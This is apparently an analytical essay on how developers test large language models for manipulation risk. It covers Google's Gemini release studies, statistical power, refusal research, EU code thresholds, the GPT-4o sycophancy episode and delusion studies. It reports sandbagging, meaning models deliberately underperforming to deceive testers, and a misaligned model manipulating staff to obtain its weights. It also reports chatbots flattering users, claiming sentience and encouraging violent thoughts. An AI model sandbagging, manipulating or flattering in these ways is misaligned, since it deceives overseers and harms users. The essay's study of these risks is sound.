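Benchmarks take even less effort, since a developer can run them overnight and repeat them on every version. DarkBench tests for manipulative design patterns such as flattery and tricks to keep users talking. MACHIAVELLI measures deception, manipulation and power-seeking, and PersuSafety tests whether a model refuses unethical persuasion tasks. But Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation succeeds only if a human changes their mind, and benchmarks don't involve humans. They also object that many benchmarks use games or artificial contests that are far removed from real conversations, such as one about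 someone's pension.

This objection is decisive against tests of outcome harm, but not against tests of process harm. If a model lies to a simulated pensioner, the test has shown that the model will lie, however a real pensioner would have responded.

### How a study became a release finding

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company used a manipulation test to make a decision. Google recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, an online research platform. One group talked with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The other group read flashcards. Google then compared the groups' changes in opinion and their willingness to sign a petition or donate.

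Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both did significantly better than the flashcards on most measures, but did not differ significantly from each other. Google reported that the results "did not near alert thresholds", its early warning levels, and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical capability level (CCL) for manipulation. It therefore judged the model acceptable to deploy.

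Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when helping a user decide. The increase had little effect on Google's decision about the CCL, because the CCL concerns misuse and Google relies mainly on efficacy to assess it. Google said it saw no evidence that the extra tactics made the model more effective, and that it would keep monitoring them. For users who want neutral help, the increase is more relevant than the efficacy result.

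Google does not publish the value of the alert threshold in the Gemini 3 Pro report or in its April 2026 framework, so readers cannot check what "near" means. There may not be a single number, because the framework lets Google set the threshold using test results, expert assessments and other information.

The cybersecurity section of the same report is more informative because it lets outsiders see the basis for Google's judgement, even if they disagree with it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, which put it over the alert threshold. It solved none of 13 more realistic challenges that simulate an entire attack, and Google used this result to argue that the model was still below the CCL.

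### What 610 people can show

A study can miss a real difference if it has too few participants. Google gives the group sizes as 421 people with the chatbot and 189 with the flashcards for each model. Suppose that 20% of the flashcard group would sign a petition, and that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. The smallest difference that the study could reliably detect is roughly:

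Standard error = √[0.2 × 0.8 × (1/421 + 1/189)] ≈ 0.035

Detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.035 ≈ 0.10

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For the study to have that chance of detecting an effect, the chatbot would have to raise the signing rate from 20% to about 30%. If the true rate were 25%, the study would probably report no significant effect.

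The larger studies suggest that smaller ones can miss real effects. On policy, the manipulative chatbot raised petition-signing from 34% to 40%. A study with groups of 421 and 189 people would detect an effect of that size only a little more than a third of the time. Effects on donations are even harder to detect, since donations rose only from 12% to 15%, and the increase was not statistically significant even with about 1,200 people in each group.

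That calculation compares a chatbot with flashcards, and comparing Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro requires a different one. If 421 people talked with each model and the starting rate was 20%, a direct comparison could reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points. If Google instead compared how far each model outperformed its own separate flashcard group, the detectable difference would rise to about 14 points, because the random variation in all four groups would add up. Belief flips are harder to compare than petitions because only people who started out opposed can flip.

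"No significant difference" therefore means that Google did not detect an increase, which is much weaker than showing that there was none. Small increases could also accumulate. If each new model raised the signing rate by three points, a study this size would usually miss each increase, but the total would be 12 points after four releases. Google's comparison with flashcards offers some protection because it would eventually reveal a gradual rise, as long as the company keeps using the same cards and similar participants.

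A developer could make a stronger claim by deciding in advance how large an increase it would accept, then showing that the plausible range for the true increase lies entirely below that limit. This would take far more people. Even detecting a two-point difference between two models, from a baseline of 20%, would require about 6,500 participants for each model. Government and academic researchers, including staff of the UK AI Security Institute, ran the British political experiments on a comparable scale.

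A new model that is only as persuasive as Gemini 2.5 Pro is not necessarily safe, because Gemini 2.5 Pro may already have been persuasive enough to do harm.

The study could still be good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was far from its alert threshold. With these group sizes, the margin of error on a 20% rate is about 7 points either way. If the threshold were a 40-point increase and the model had produced a 10-point one, 610 people would be plenty. The study is much better at ruling out a very large effect than a small one, but only Google knows how large an effect it was trying to rule out.

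The release study also measured petitions and donations in a single country. Akbulut and colleagues later found the largest odds ratios in finance and concluded that results from one subject do not predict those in another. They tested only one-to-one text conversations and did not cover companionship, romance or mental health, where users may be most vulnerable. Google has released the materials so that others can run the same studies. King says the company will next examine audio, video, images and AI agents, and is exploring how to test deeply held personal beliefs ethically.

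### Will the model agree to do it?

Google's efficacy studies measure what Gemini can do when it follows instructions to persuade. Gemini's usefulness to a propagandist also depends on whether it refuses those instructions, and outside researchers have done some of the more revealing work on refusals.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects including radicalisation and child sexual abuse. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus almost always attempted persuasion on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and did so less often on plainly harmful ones. By February 2026, newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests on extreme topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, and the researchers did not need to trick it.

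That is hard to reconcile with the outside testing that Google commissioned. The testers used about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harms to democracy, and Google reports a low rate of "overtly harmful" responses. The two groups may have been counting different things. A polite, well-argued case for an extremist position is an attempt at persuasion, and probably the kind a skilled recruiter would prefer, but an automated classifier might not label it overtly harmful.

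Kowal and colleagues counted attempts but did not measure whether they worked. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured both whether models were willing to promote conspiracy theories and whether they succeeded. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models had their standard safeguards, but their instructions allowed them to lie.

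Several leading models could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, and participants rated the misleading chatbot as more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked the theory. However, arguments against the theories produced very large changes in belief more often than arguments for them did, and a later correction reversed the effect of the misleading arguments. Instructing a model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting a conspiracy theory, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to do so.

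The instruction to be accurate protects people only if the developer builds it into the model, because a propagandist would leave it out. But these results show that a developer can reduce this kind of misuse without making its model less persuasive in general. Developers need to test both whether a model refuses and how persuasive it is with its safeguards bypassed. The bypassed test doesn't count refusals like GPT-5.2's, but without it developers wouldn't know what the model could do for someone who got around them.

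Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, devotes about 15 pages to manipulation, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. The 15 pages include threat models, an assessment against the CCL and independent external testing. In a separate part, Google evaluates how well its misuse safeguards cover dangerous requests and withstand attempts to get around them. That part has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, but none on manipulation.

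## Why capability thresholds fit manipulation badly

When Google decided that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its manipulation threshold, it reasoned much as it does about weapons and cyberattacks. The literature on safety cases calls this an inability argument. For manipulation, it runs as follows:

1. Severe harm through manipulation requires a model with capability X.
2. Tests show that this model lacks X.
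3. The risk of severe harm from this model is therefore acceptable.

In the strongest argument described in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the developer claims that its system could not cause serious harm, however people changed or used it. A developer that could show this would not need to know anything about its customers. But the severity of harm from manipulation depends largely on how people use the model. This makes it hard to state what it means for the system to be unable to cause serious harm, and hard to test whether that holds however people change or use it.

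### Bottlenecks in weapons and cyberattacks

The argument works best when an attacker has to get past a bottleneck. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon must complete a series of difficult steps, and failing at one can end the attempt. Google tests its models with multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry knowledge that it considers necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. A low score is therefore fairly reassuring, even though a high score is only weak evidence that a model could help someone cause harm.

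Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. It divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions, and asked specialists what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could automate. Evaluators can use these estimates to roughly convert a model's test score into the money it would save an attacker. Failed tests are also informative, since a model that can't complete a simulated attack probably can't complete a real one without help.

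Google reports no comparable breakdown for manipulation. It began with a general account of the harms persuasive AI might cause, then focused on the high-risk subjects where its own experts thought severe harm was "least remote".

METR had similar trouble with its template for a hypothetical developer. The November 2025 version has two cyber tiers and a tier for chemical and biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people. Under harmful manipulation, it has an ellipsis where the tier should be, followed by a list of safeguards. This is partly because the EU code gives developers little guidance on turning measurable tiers into a working system, as *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes. But the same gap affects all four risks, and METR drafted tiers for the other three.

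A propagandist faces no equivalent bottleneck. Even a clumsy leaflet wins over a few readers, so no minimum level of skill separates harmless from dangerous persuasion.

### Small effects and close elections

Suppose that 10 million people vote in a two-way election, and one side uses a model to hold persuasive conversations with 2 million of them. If 1% of those people switch to that side, it gains 20,000 votes and its opponent loses 20,000, which shifts the margin by 40,000 votes, or 0.4% of the total. That would change the result if the side using the model would otherwise have lost by 30,000 votes, but not if it would have lost by 300,000.

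The model is equally persuasive in both elections. A campaign overturns a result when:

2 × share of voters reached × share of those who switch > winning margin as a share of all votes

The table shows what share of the voters reached would have to switch for the result to change.

| Margin without the campaign | 2% of voters reached | 20% reached | 50% reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% of votes | 5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
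| 1% of votes | 25% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 5% of votes | Impossible | 12.5% | 5% |

A developer looking for capability X needs a single figure, but the share of reached voters that a campaign must switch to change the result can vary from 0.2% to more than 100%. The risk depends mostly on the campaign's reach and the margin of victory, which are not properties of the model. Reach depends on price, distribution and whether voters want to talk. The margin depends on the candidates, and nobody knows it until after the vote. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes out of almost six million. A campaign that reached a fifth of those voters could have reversed the result by switching about one in 4,400 of them.

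This simplified example assumes that everyone who switches goes the same way and that the other side does nothing. If the campaign only persuades an opponent's supporter to stay at home, the gap moves by one vote instead of two. The 1% is also an assumption. In the eight-week field experiment with a covert assistant, the estimated shift on a ballot question was about one percentage point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A study of more than 3,000 people can therefore fail to confirm an effect large enough to decide a close election.

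The same arithmetic undermines pass marks that look strict. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed safety case for manipulation so far. It covers a model that tries to manipulate its developer's own staff, for example into giving it access to its weights. The paper's sample pass mark is 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. To show this, testers would need about 4,600 attempts at each task without a success. Realistic tests need human participants, so they would be very expensive.

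Even this standard leaves some risk inside a company, because a model that succeeded 0.1% of the time would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. But the staff would probably notice some of the failed attempts, whereas voters who ignore a chatbot's arguments have no reason to report them. If a model persuaded 0.1% of the 2 million voters in the example to switch sides, the gap would move by 4,000 votes, enough to decide a very close race.

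Small effects matter outside elections too. If a financial chatbot persuades a million people to pay €20 a year in unnecessary fees, together they lose €20 million a year, though hardly anyone would call a single case severe. Akbulut and colleagues justify measuring minor effects on the grounds that they may indicate larger harm across a society. By contrast, a million slightly helpful answers about laboratory technique, given to a million different people, do not add up to a weapon.

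### One skill, many targets and uses

Testers can't copy a population and attack the copy as often as they like, as they can with a computer network. Akbulut and colleagues' results varied by subject and country. Americans were more likely than Britons to donate and to strengthen their existing beliefs on policy, even though the two countries are fairly similar. A developer can therefore show only that its model lacks a manipulative capability when it talks to certain people about certain subjects.

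Averages can also hide the people most at risk. An average shift of one point on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved by a point, or that one person in a hundred moved from one end to the other. The second result matters far more to a fraudster, who can ignore the 99 people who didn't move.

Customers also want models to have this skill. A clinic would like a model that can find out why a patient distrusts a vaccine and patiently answer the objection, and a campaign against vaccines would want the same skill for the opposite purpose. A tutor has to talk students out of misconceptions. In the conspiracy-theory experiments, the same models could both strengthen and weaken false beliefs. A limit on persuasiveness would restrict all of these uses.

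Like persuasion, biology and hacking skills have good uses, but relatively few people need the dangerous parts. METR's template lets a developer offer advanced hacking and biology help only to customers whose identity it has checked, and recommends removing hazardous biological and chemical material from the training data. Neither measure works well for persuasion, because nearly every customer wants a model that explains things convincingly, and models don't learn to do that from a separate body of hazardous text. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer still won't know what to remove from the training data or which customers to restrict.

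A threshold also needs a baseline, and nobody has agreed on one for ordinary human persuasion. In the 2026 contest between AI and human experts, the AI shifted opinions by about 13 points, which was 2.8 times the effect of ordinary online workers, 1.9 times that of professional canvassers and 1.3 times that of coached debaters. If a developer set a tier at twice the human level, the AI would reach it when compared with the online workers but not with the canvassers or debaters. These ratios also don't account for cost, and a campaign might well prefer a model that persuades half as well as a canvasser at a hundredth of the price.

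Comparisons with humans can also mislead because an AI might use strategies with no human equivalent, a point that *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes in a discussion of loss of control. In persuasion, one model could hold 50,000 conversations at once and learn which replies work, which no canvasser can do. Choosing a baseline is easier in biological testing, where Google and Anthropic have both compared help from a model with what people can find on the internet. That baseline is partly a convention, but the two companies share it.

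### Tests that ethics forbids

A developer can let a model attack a copy of a company's network without limiting the damage. For biology, Google drew on a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories that tested whether AI models helped novices with physical laboratory work relevant to a biological threat, compared with a control group that had only the internet. Such a trial can measure practical skill without anyone making a weapon.

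In a manipulation test, any harm would fall on the volunteer. A full-strength test might cost someone their pension or persuade them to give up cancer treatment, and no ethics board would approve it. Researchers use small bonuses and fictitious products instead, then have to extrapolate from the results to decisions with serious consequences.

It is unclear whether manipulation tests with small stakes overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. A study that offers a $3 bonus may overstate the danger, because people may think harder when they have more to lose. It may also understate the danger, because people outside the study may be frightened, exhausted or attached to a chatbot they have used for a year.

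Testers may also not see the model at its most persuasive. A campaign could train a model on the reactions of hundreds of thousands of real voters, while Google's release study had 610 participants. Google acknowledges that other groups may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than it puts into assessing the risk.

A model may also deliberately underperform in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that deceiving testers in this way is itself manipulation, so a low score is least trustworthy for the models that manipulate best. One check is to add random noise to the model's parameters. A weak model should get gradually worse, while a sandbagging model may improve at first, because the noise disrupts the sandbagging before it damages the underlying ability. Dassanayake and colleagues caution that no existing check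 gives complete assurance.

### Harm that investigators cannot trace

Mistakes in a threshold would matter less if later events exposed them. The EU *Code of Practice* requires a serious-incident report to state the dates of the incident, who was affected and what chain of events led to it, and to analyse the model outputs that contributed. A company that has suffered a cyberattack can often supply much of this information. A voter who changed her mind after talking to a chatbot will also have read the news, seen advertisements and talked to her family, and may not know what persuaded her.

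When a listed harm has occurred, developers don't need proof that the model caused it before they report. They only need to suspect this "with reasonable likelihood". That lower standard helps when a person has died after months of conversation with a chatbot, but it helps less with a changed belief, which is not a listed harm in itself and may not look like harm to anyone.

Developers have little chance to correct a bad manipulation threshold. It could stay too high for years without any visible failure, whereas a series of successful attacks would eventually reveal that a cyber threshold was too high. Under the code, developers should consider the historical accuracy of similar assessments when they choose a safety margin, but there is hardly any such record for manipulation.

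### Are the other thresholds any better?

Defenders of a manipulation threshold can reply, with good evidence, that the tests for other dangers are weak too. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google describes model evaluations for weapons as "often highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", and says its estimates of the harm are highly uncertain because there is so little historical data. METR warns that benchmark scores have no clear mapping to real-world harm, and it makes no exception for cyberattacks or weapons.

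The biological thresholds can also shift. Google at first could not rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached its weapons threshold, then concluded after further analysis that it had not. After Google revised its framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold for weapons. METR defines its biological tier partly by reference to models whose developers took precautions because they were unsure. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, criticises Google for not explaining how "significant" harm from weapons differs from "severe" harm, although its two weapons thresholds depend on the distinction.

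Tests for loss of control may be even weaker. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* works through a safety case for a company called RobotCorp and lists its "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the case's claims. The tests of whether a model understands its own situation are narrow and may measure something else. Two of the main claims rely on the same kind of proxy test, so one flaw could undermine both. Tools and memory could also give the released model abilities that the tested version lacked.

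Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists in safety engineering, make a broader criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They object to AI developers calling a system safe because they looked for problems before release and found none. Passengers trust an aircraft because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not only because it didn't crash in tests. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and in established practice a safety case covers a system from early development until its retirement. By that standard, an inability argument alone would be inadequate for any of the four dangers on the EU list.

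When the target is one person or a small group, manipulation seems to differ from biological risks only in degree. A model that spent months trying to win over an engineer or a government official would need several abilities, so testers can look for a missing one that might hold it back. Dassanayake and colleagues list three: awareness of its own situation, strategic planning, and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. A developer could argue that a model without them would fail. The researchers consider this argument weaker than a direct test, because the list may be incomplete and strength in one ability may make up for weakness in another. Tests for biological risks raise much the same doubts.

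For large populations, the difference is more fundamental, and better tests would not remove it. A developer with a perfect measurement of persuasiveness still could not know whether the harm would be severe without also knowing how many people the model would reach and what the margin would be. The danger of biological weapons also depends on circumstances, such as how many people want to build one and can get the materials. But a single success could be catastrophic, so a developer can reasonably treat any substantial help as unacceptable, which it can't do with a single persuaded voter.

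In the same report, Google called research on its stealth and situational-awareness tests for misalignment "nascent" and set no explicit acceptance criteria for those tests. It also called research on manipulation "nascent", but let a result below the threshold count towards approving the model. It could have handled manipulation the same way, publishing the results without treating them as a pass.

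### Tiers tied to scenarios

Developers can improve on a single threshold in several ways, most of which the EU code already allows. Tiers can include metrics besides capability, and the code lists the number of end-users as a possible source of systemic risk. A developer could therefore define a tier partly by how many people use the model.

For example, a model might qualify for a tier if it can switch 3% of the people it talks to from one party to another in a 15-minute conversation, and products built on it reach a tenth of a country's voters in the six months before an election. Together, these would be enough to overturn a margin of just under 0.6%. Readers could dispute the numbers, but they would know what the developer was claiming.

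If a model stayed below this tier, the developer would have evidence about that scenario but little about any other. Testing more scenarios would be expensive. Akbulut and colleagues' nine studies had about 1,120 participants each. Testing three topics in each of the EU's 27 countries would take 81 studies of that size, with about 91,000 people in total.

Benchmarks cost less and cover more behaviours. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) sorts 19 public benchmarks under the code's four risks. It first links each benchmark to a specific harm, because the legal categories are broad and the benchmarks measure narrow behaviours. This makes the reasoning easier to check. But benchmarks don't measure how voters respond, so they can't show whether a manipulative answer would affect a large population.

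### Limits on propensity

A developer could also limit how often its model uses manipulative tactics when nobody has asked it to. Testers can measure this rate before release without harming anyone or having to decide whether the outcome was bad. A low rate would be good evidence that the model seldom manipulates its own users in the kinds of conversation tested.

However, even a low rate can produce many manipulative replies when a model is widely used. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics in 1.9% of its replies to simulated users when its only instruction was to help. If real use matched that rate, a service that sent 100 million replies a day would send 1.9 million containing at least one manipulative tactic.

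A propensity limit also does little to address misuse, because a propagandist will instruct the model to manipulate people. It does not cover a campaign that wins votes with accurate but selective arguments either. It is best suited to companion apps and general assistants, where the main worry is how the product treats its own users.

### Comparison with an earlier model

Appendix 2.2 of the code sets out when a developer may skip parts of the assessment because a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The developer may do so only if it foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur, though it may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. Because the models are also compared on benchmarks of general ability, a new frontier model will rarely qualify.

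At best, the comparison shows that the new model adds little risk to what the developer has already accepted. It can't show that the reference model was safe. Any model released before the code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Such a model may never have been tested for manipulation. If harm is hard to trace, the developer may lack grounds for concern only because nobody has found the evidence.

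Small increases in persuasiveness could accumulate across versions. The code seems to prevent a developer from using one exempted model as the reference for the next, because a reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and exempted models skip parts of it. But a developer can still put each new model through the full assessment, accept it partly because it looks no more persuasive than the last one, and then use it as the next reference.

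Suppose that each accepted version switches a tenth more voters than the one before. In the election example, seven such steps would raise the share who switch from 1% to 1.95%, which would move the gap by about 78,000 votes instead of 40,000. No single step would look important. Testers would need about 160,000 participants for each model to reliably detect the first step, from 1% to 1.1%. Developers could reduce this problem by keeping one old model as a permanent reference and reporting the total change from that model.

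### Wider safety margins

A developer that is unsure of its measurements could set its tier well below the level it considers dangerous. Google already does something similar, treating a threshold as reached if it can't rule that out. A wide margin helps allow for small samples, users who get more out of a model than testers did, and improvements after release.

A safety margin can't make up for a missing variable. If a campaign reaches between 20% and 50% of voters, the share of those voters it must persuade to switch ranges from 0.2% to 12.5% in the table, a more than sixtyfold difference. A safety margin wide enough for the closest elections would probably put every capable chatbot over the threshold. The developer would then need to apply the safeguards to all its models. That might be a sensible policy, but the threshold would no longer separate models that need safeguards from those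 that don't.

### Monitoring after release

Of these repairs, only monitoring can measure reach directly. The code suggests methods such as user feedback, privacy-preserving analysis of logs and watching social media for patterns of use. With these, a developer could estimate how many people discuss an election with its model, how often the model uses manipulative tactics with real users, and whether groups of accounts are running a coordinated campaign.

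A developer could not tell from logs alone whether the conversations changed anyone's mind. To find out, it could recruit volunteers, give a random half of them the new version a few weeks later than the rest, and survey both groups. The results would be much better evidence of the model's effect in ordinary use than a conversation on an assigned topic. They still would not show how people voted, and volunteers may behave differently because they know about the survey.

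The code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. But this duty does not apply to a model that the developer considers similarly safe or safer for the same risk. A developer that relies on Appendix 2.2 for manipulation therefore also avoids some of the outside scrutiny that could reveal a gradual increase.

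Monitoring can't justify the first release, because it needs users. It can support a gradual one, in which the developer starts with a small audience, limits how many political conversations each account can hold, and expands access if the results are reassuring. The developer would then rely more on safeguards than on the model's inability to persuade. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* finds this kind of case stronger, since many objections that would defeat an argument based on inability alone matter less when the case relies mainly on controls. But this approach works only while the developer controls access. Once people can download a model and run it themselves, the developer can't see or limit their conversations.

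## Epistemic harms that involve no manipulator

Tests for manipulation are designed to detect a persuader, either a person who misuses the model or a model that steers its users, but many of the harms people fear from AI involve neither. A chatbot can leave someone with worse beliefs just by agreeing with them, and large numbers of people can move towards the same opinion because they all consulted similar models. Neither the EU code's phrase "strategic distortion" nor Google's treatment of manipulation as misuse fits these cases well. The clearest example so far of harm without a persuader came from a routine product update.

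### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem arose in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together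 they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's release tests missed the model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' response. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user, and this problem didn't involve one.

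By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce known limitations with its updates.

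These commitments are voluntary. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk list ten days before it completed the rollout. Keeping persuasion on the list would probably have made no difference, because the old scale measured how well a model changed people's minds, and this model caused harm by agreeing with what they already thought.

The EU code's entry on manipulation probably would not have covered the update either, because OpenAI wanted to please its users and had no particular belief to promote. The Commission says the AI Act's ban can cover techniques a system learned from human feedback, and a regulator could similarly argue that a model trained on approval has learned a strategy for winning it. That argument would be stronger against a company that knew its model was sycophantic and kept it because users came back.

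### What flattery does to judgement

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had voted against every poster, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

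In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more candid one. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the model more and rated its answers more highly. The version published in *Science* in 2026 includes three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

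Sycophancy can mislead even a person who reasons perfectly well, as Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically. Suppose that someone has seen some evidence, *d₀*, and gives each possible explanation *h* a probability, p(*h* | *d₀*). They tell a chatbot their current guess, and the chatbot replies with an example, *d₁*, chosen to fit that guess. If the person treats the example as independent evidence and updates correctly, then averaged over all the possible guesses and examples:

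E[p(*h* | *d₀*, *d₁*)] = p(*h* | *d₀*)

Such people are, on average, no closer to the truth after the conversation than before it, but each becomes surer of their own guess because they keep receiving examples that fit it.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, and received further sequences from a chatbot. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". A chatbot that offers 8-10-12 confirms the wrong guess. When the sequences were chosen at random, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 in its default state.

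A friendly tone does not seem to have caused the problem, because 11.8% of people found the rule with a version told to be enthusiastic and validating, slightly more than with the default. Only 14.1% found it even when the sequences were chosen to contradict their guesses, so agreement can't explain the whole gap between the default model and random examples. The task also took about five minutes, and nobody had a personal stake in the answer.

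The strongest evidence against the usual fear that sycophantic AI drives people further apart comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The study gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decision tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. But among people who started on opposite sides, those who talked to the AI ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that AI advice would drive people further apart.

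The two sets of results are compatible because the studies used different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with a candid one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic model with no AI at all. A sycophantic model can be worse than a candid one and still better than none, since it gives users some facts and counterarguments along with the flattery. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their model more sycophantic, its moderating effect shrank, but its users still did not end up significantly further apart than people who had no chat. The comparison with a candid model is the relevant one for a developer deciding how to train its next model.

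Researchers also disagree about whether the market will correct the problem. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no trend towards more sycophancy across 102 other models. But *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that most people chose a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones for discussing personal dilemmas, because the conversation was easy and they felt understood. The results may differ because people want more reassurance about a quarrel with a partner than about a stock forecast, or because they like the amount of flattery they already get but don't want more.

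### Conversations that reinforce delusions

The most serious reports concern people who come to believe, over weeks of conversation, that a chatbot is sentient or that they have made a historic discovery. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

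These users volunteered because something had gone wrong, so the figures describe bad cases and can't be used to estimate how common they are. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) found that a statistical model in which user and chatbot influence each other described the messages much better than one in which influence runs only one way. This makes it hard to treat the chatbot as the manipulator and the user as its target.

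*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by replaying 589 excerpts from real conversations and having an AI judge score each model's replies. The judge's verdicts matched human ones about 78% of the time. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o and 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the models, the rate of problem behaviours did not vary reliably with size or release date.

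The length of the conversation mattered more. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Short tests like those developers use for persuasion would miss that effect. Tests may also miss features of the finished product, because researchers usually query a model through its programming interface rather than through the product itself. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

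Hospital records suggest that severe cases are rare, or that doctors rarely record them. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at an American medical centre. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use had apparently worsened a psychosis. The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of these cases, and to trigger new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, but chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem also grew over that period. The researchers say their design cannot establish causation.

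OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 people according to the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. Bergson and colleagues say their estimate converges with OpenAI's, but the similarity means little because theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of all users in a week. OpenAI's figure also includes people who would have been ill without ChatGPT. Even so, if chatbots made matters worse for 1% of these users, that would be 5,600 people.

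### Many people, similar models

When millions of people consult a few similar models, their opinions could converge without any model trying to persuade them. Models do share some leanings. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda, cites studies in which most larger models lean slightly left on average, although models from the same family can differ and a single model's leaning can vary by issue.

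There is much less evidence that this changes what a population thinks. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports a simulation in which a politically neutral model influenced groups of like-minded people more than it influenced mixed groups, possibly because it introduced a view that the like-minded groups lacked. If real groups behave the same way, AI could widen the range of views within each like-minded group while making the groups more alike.

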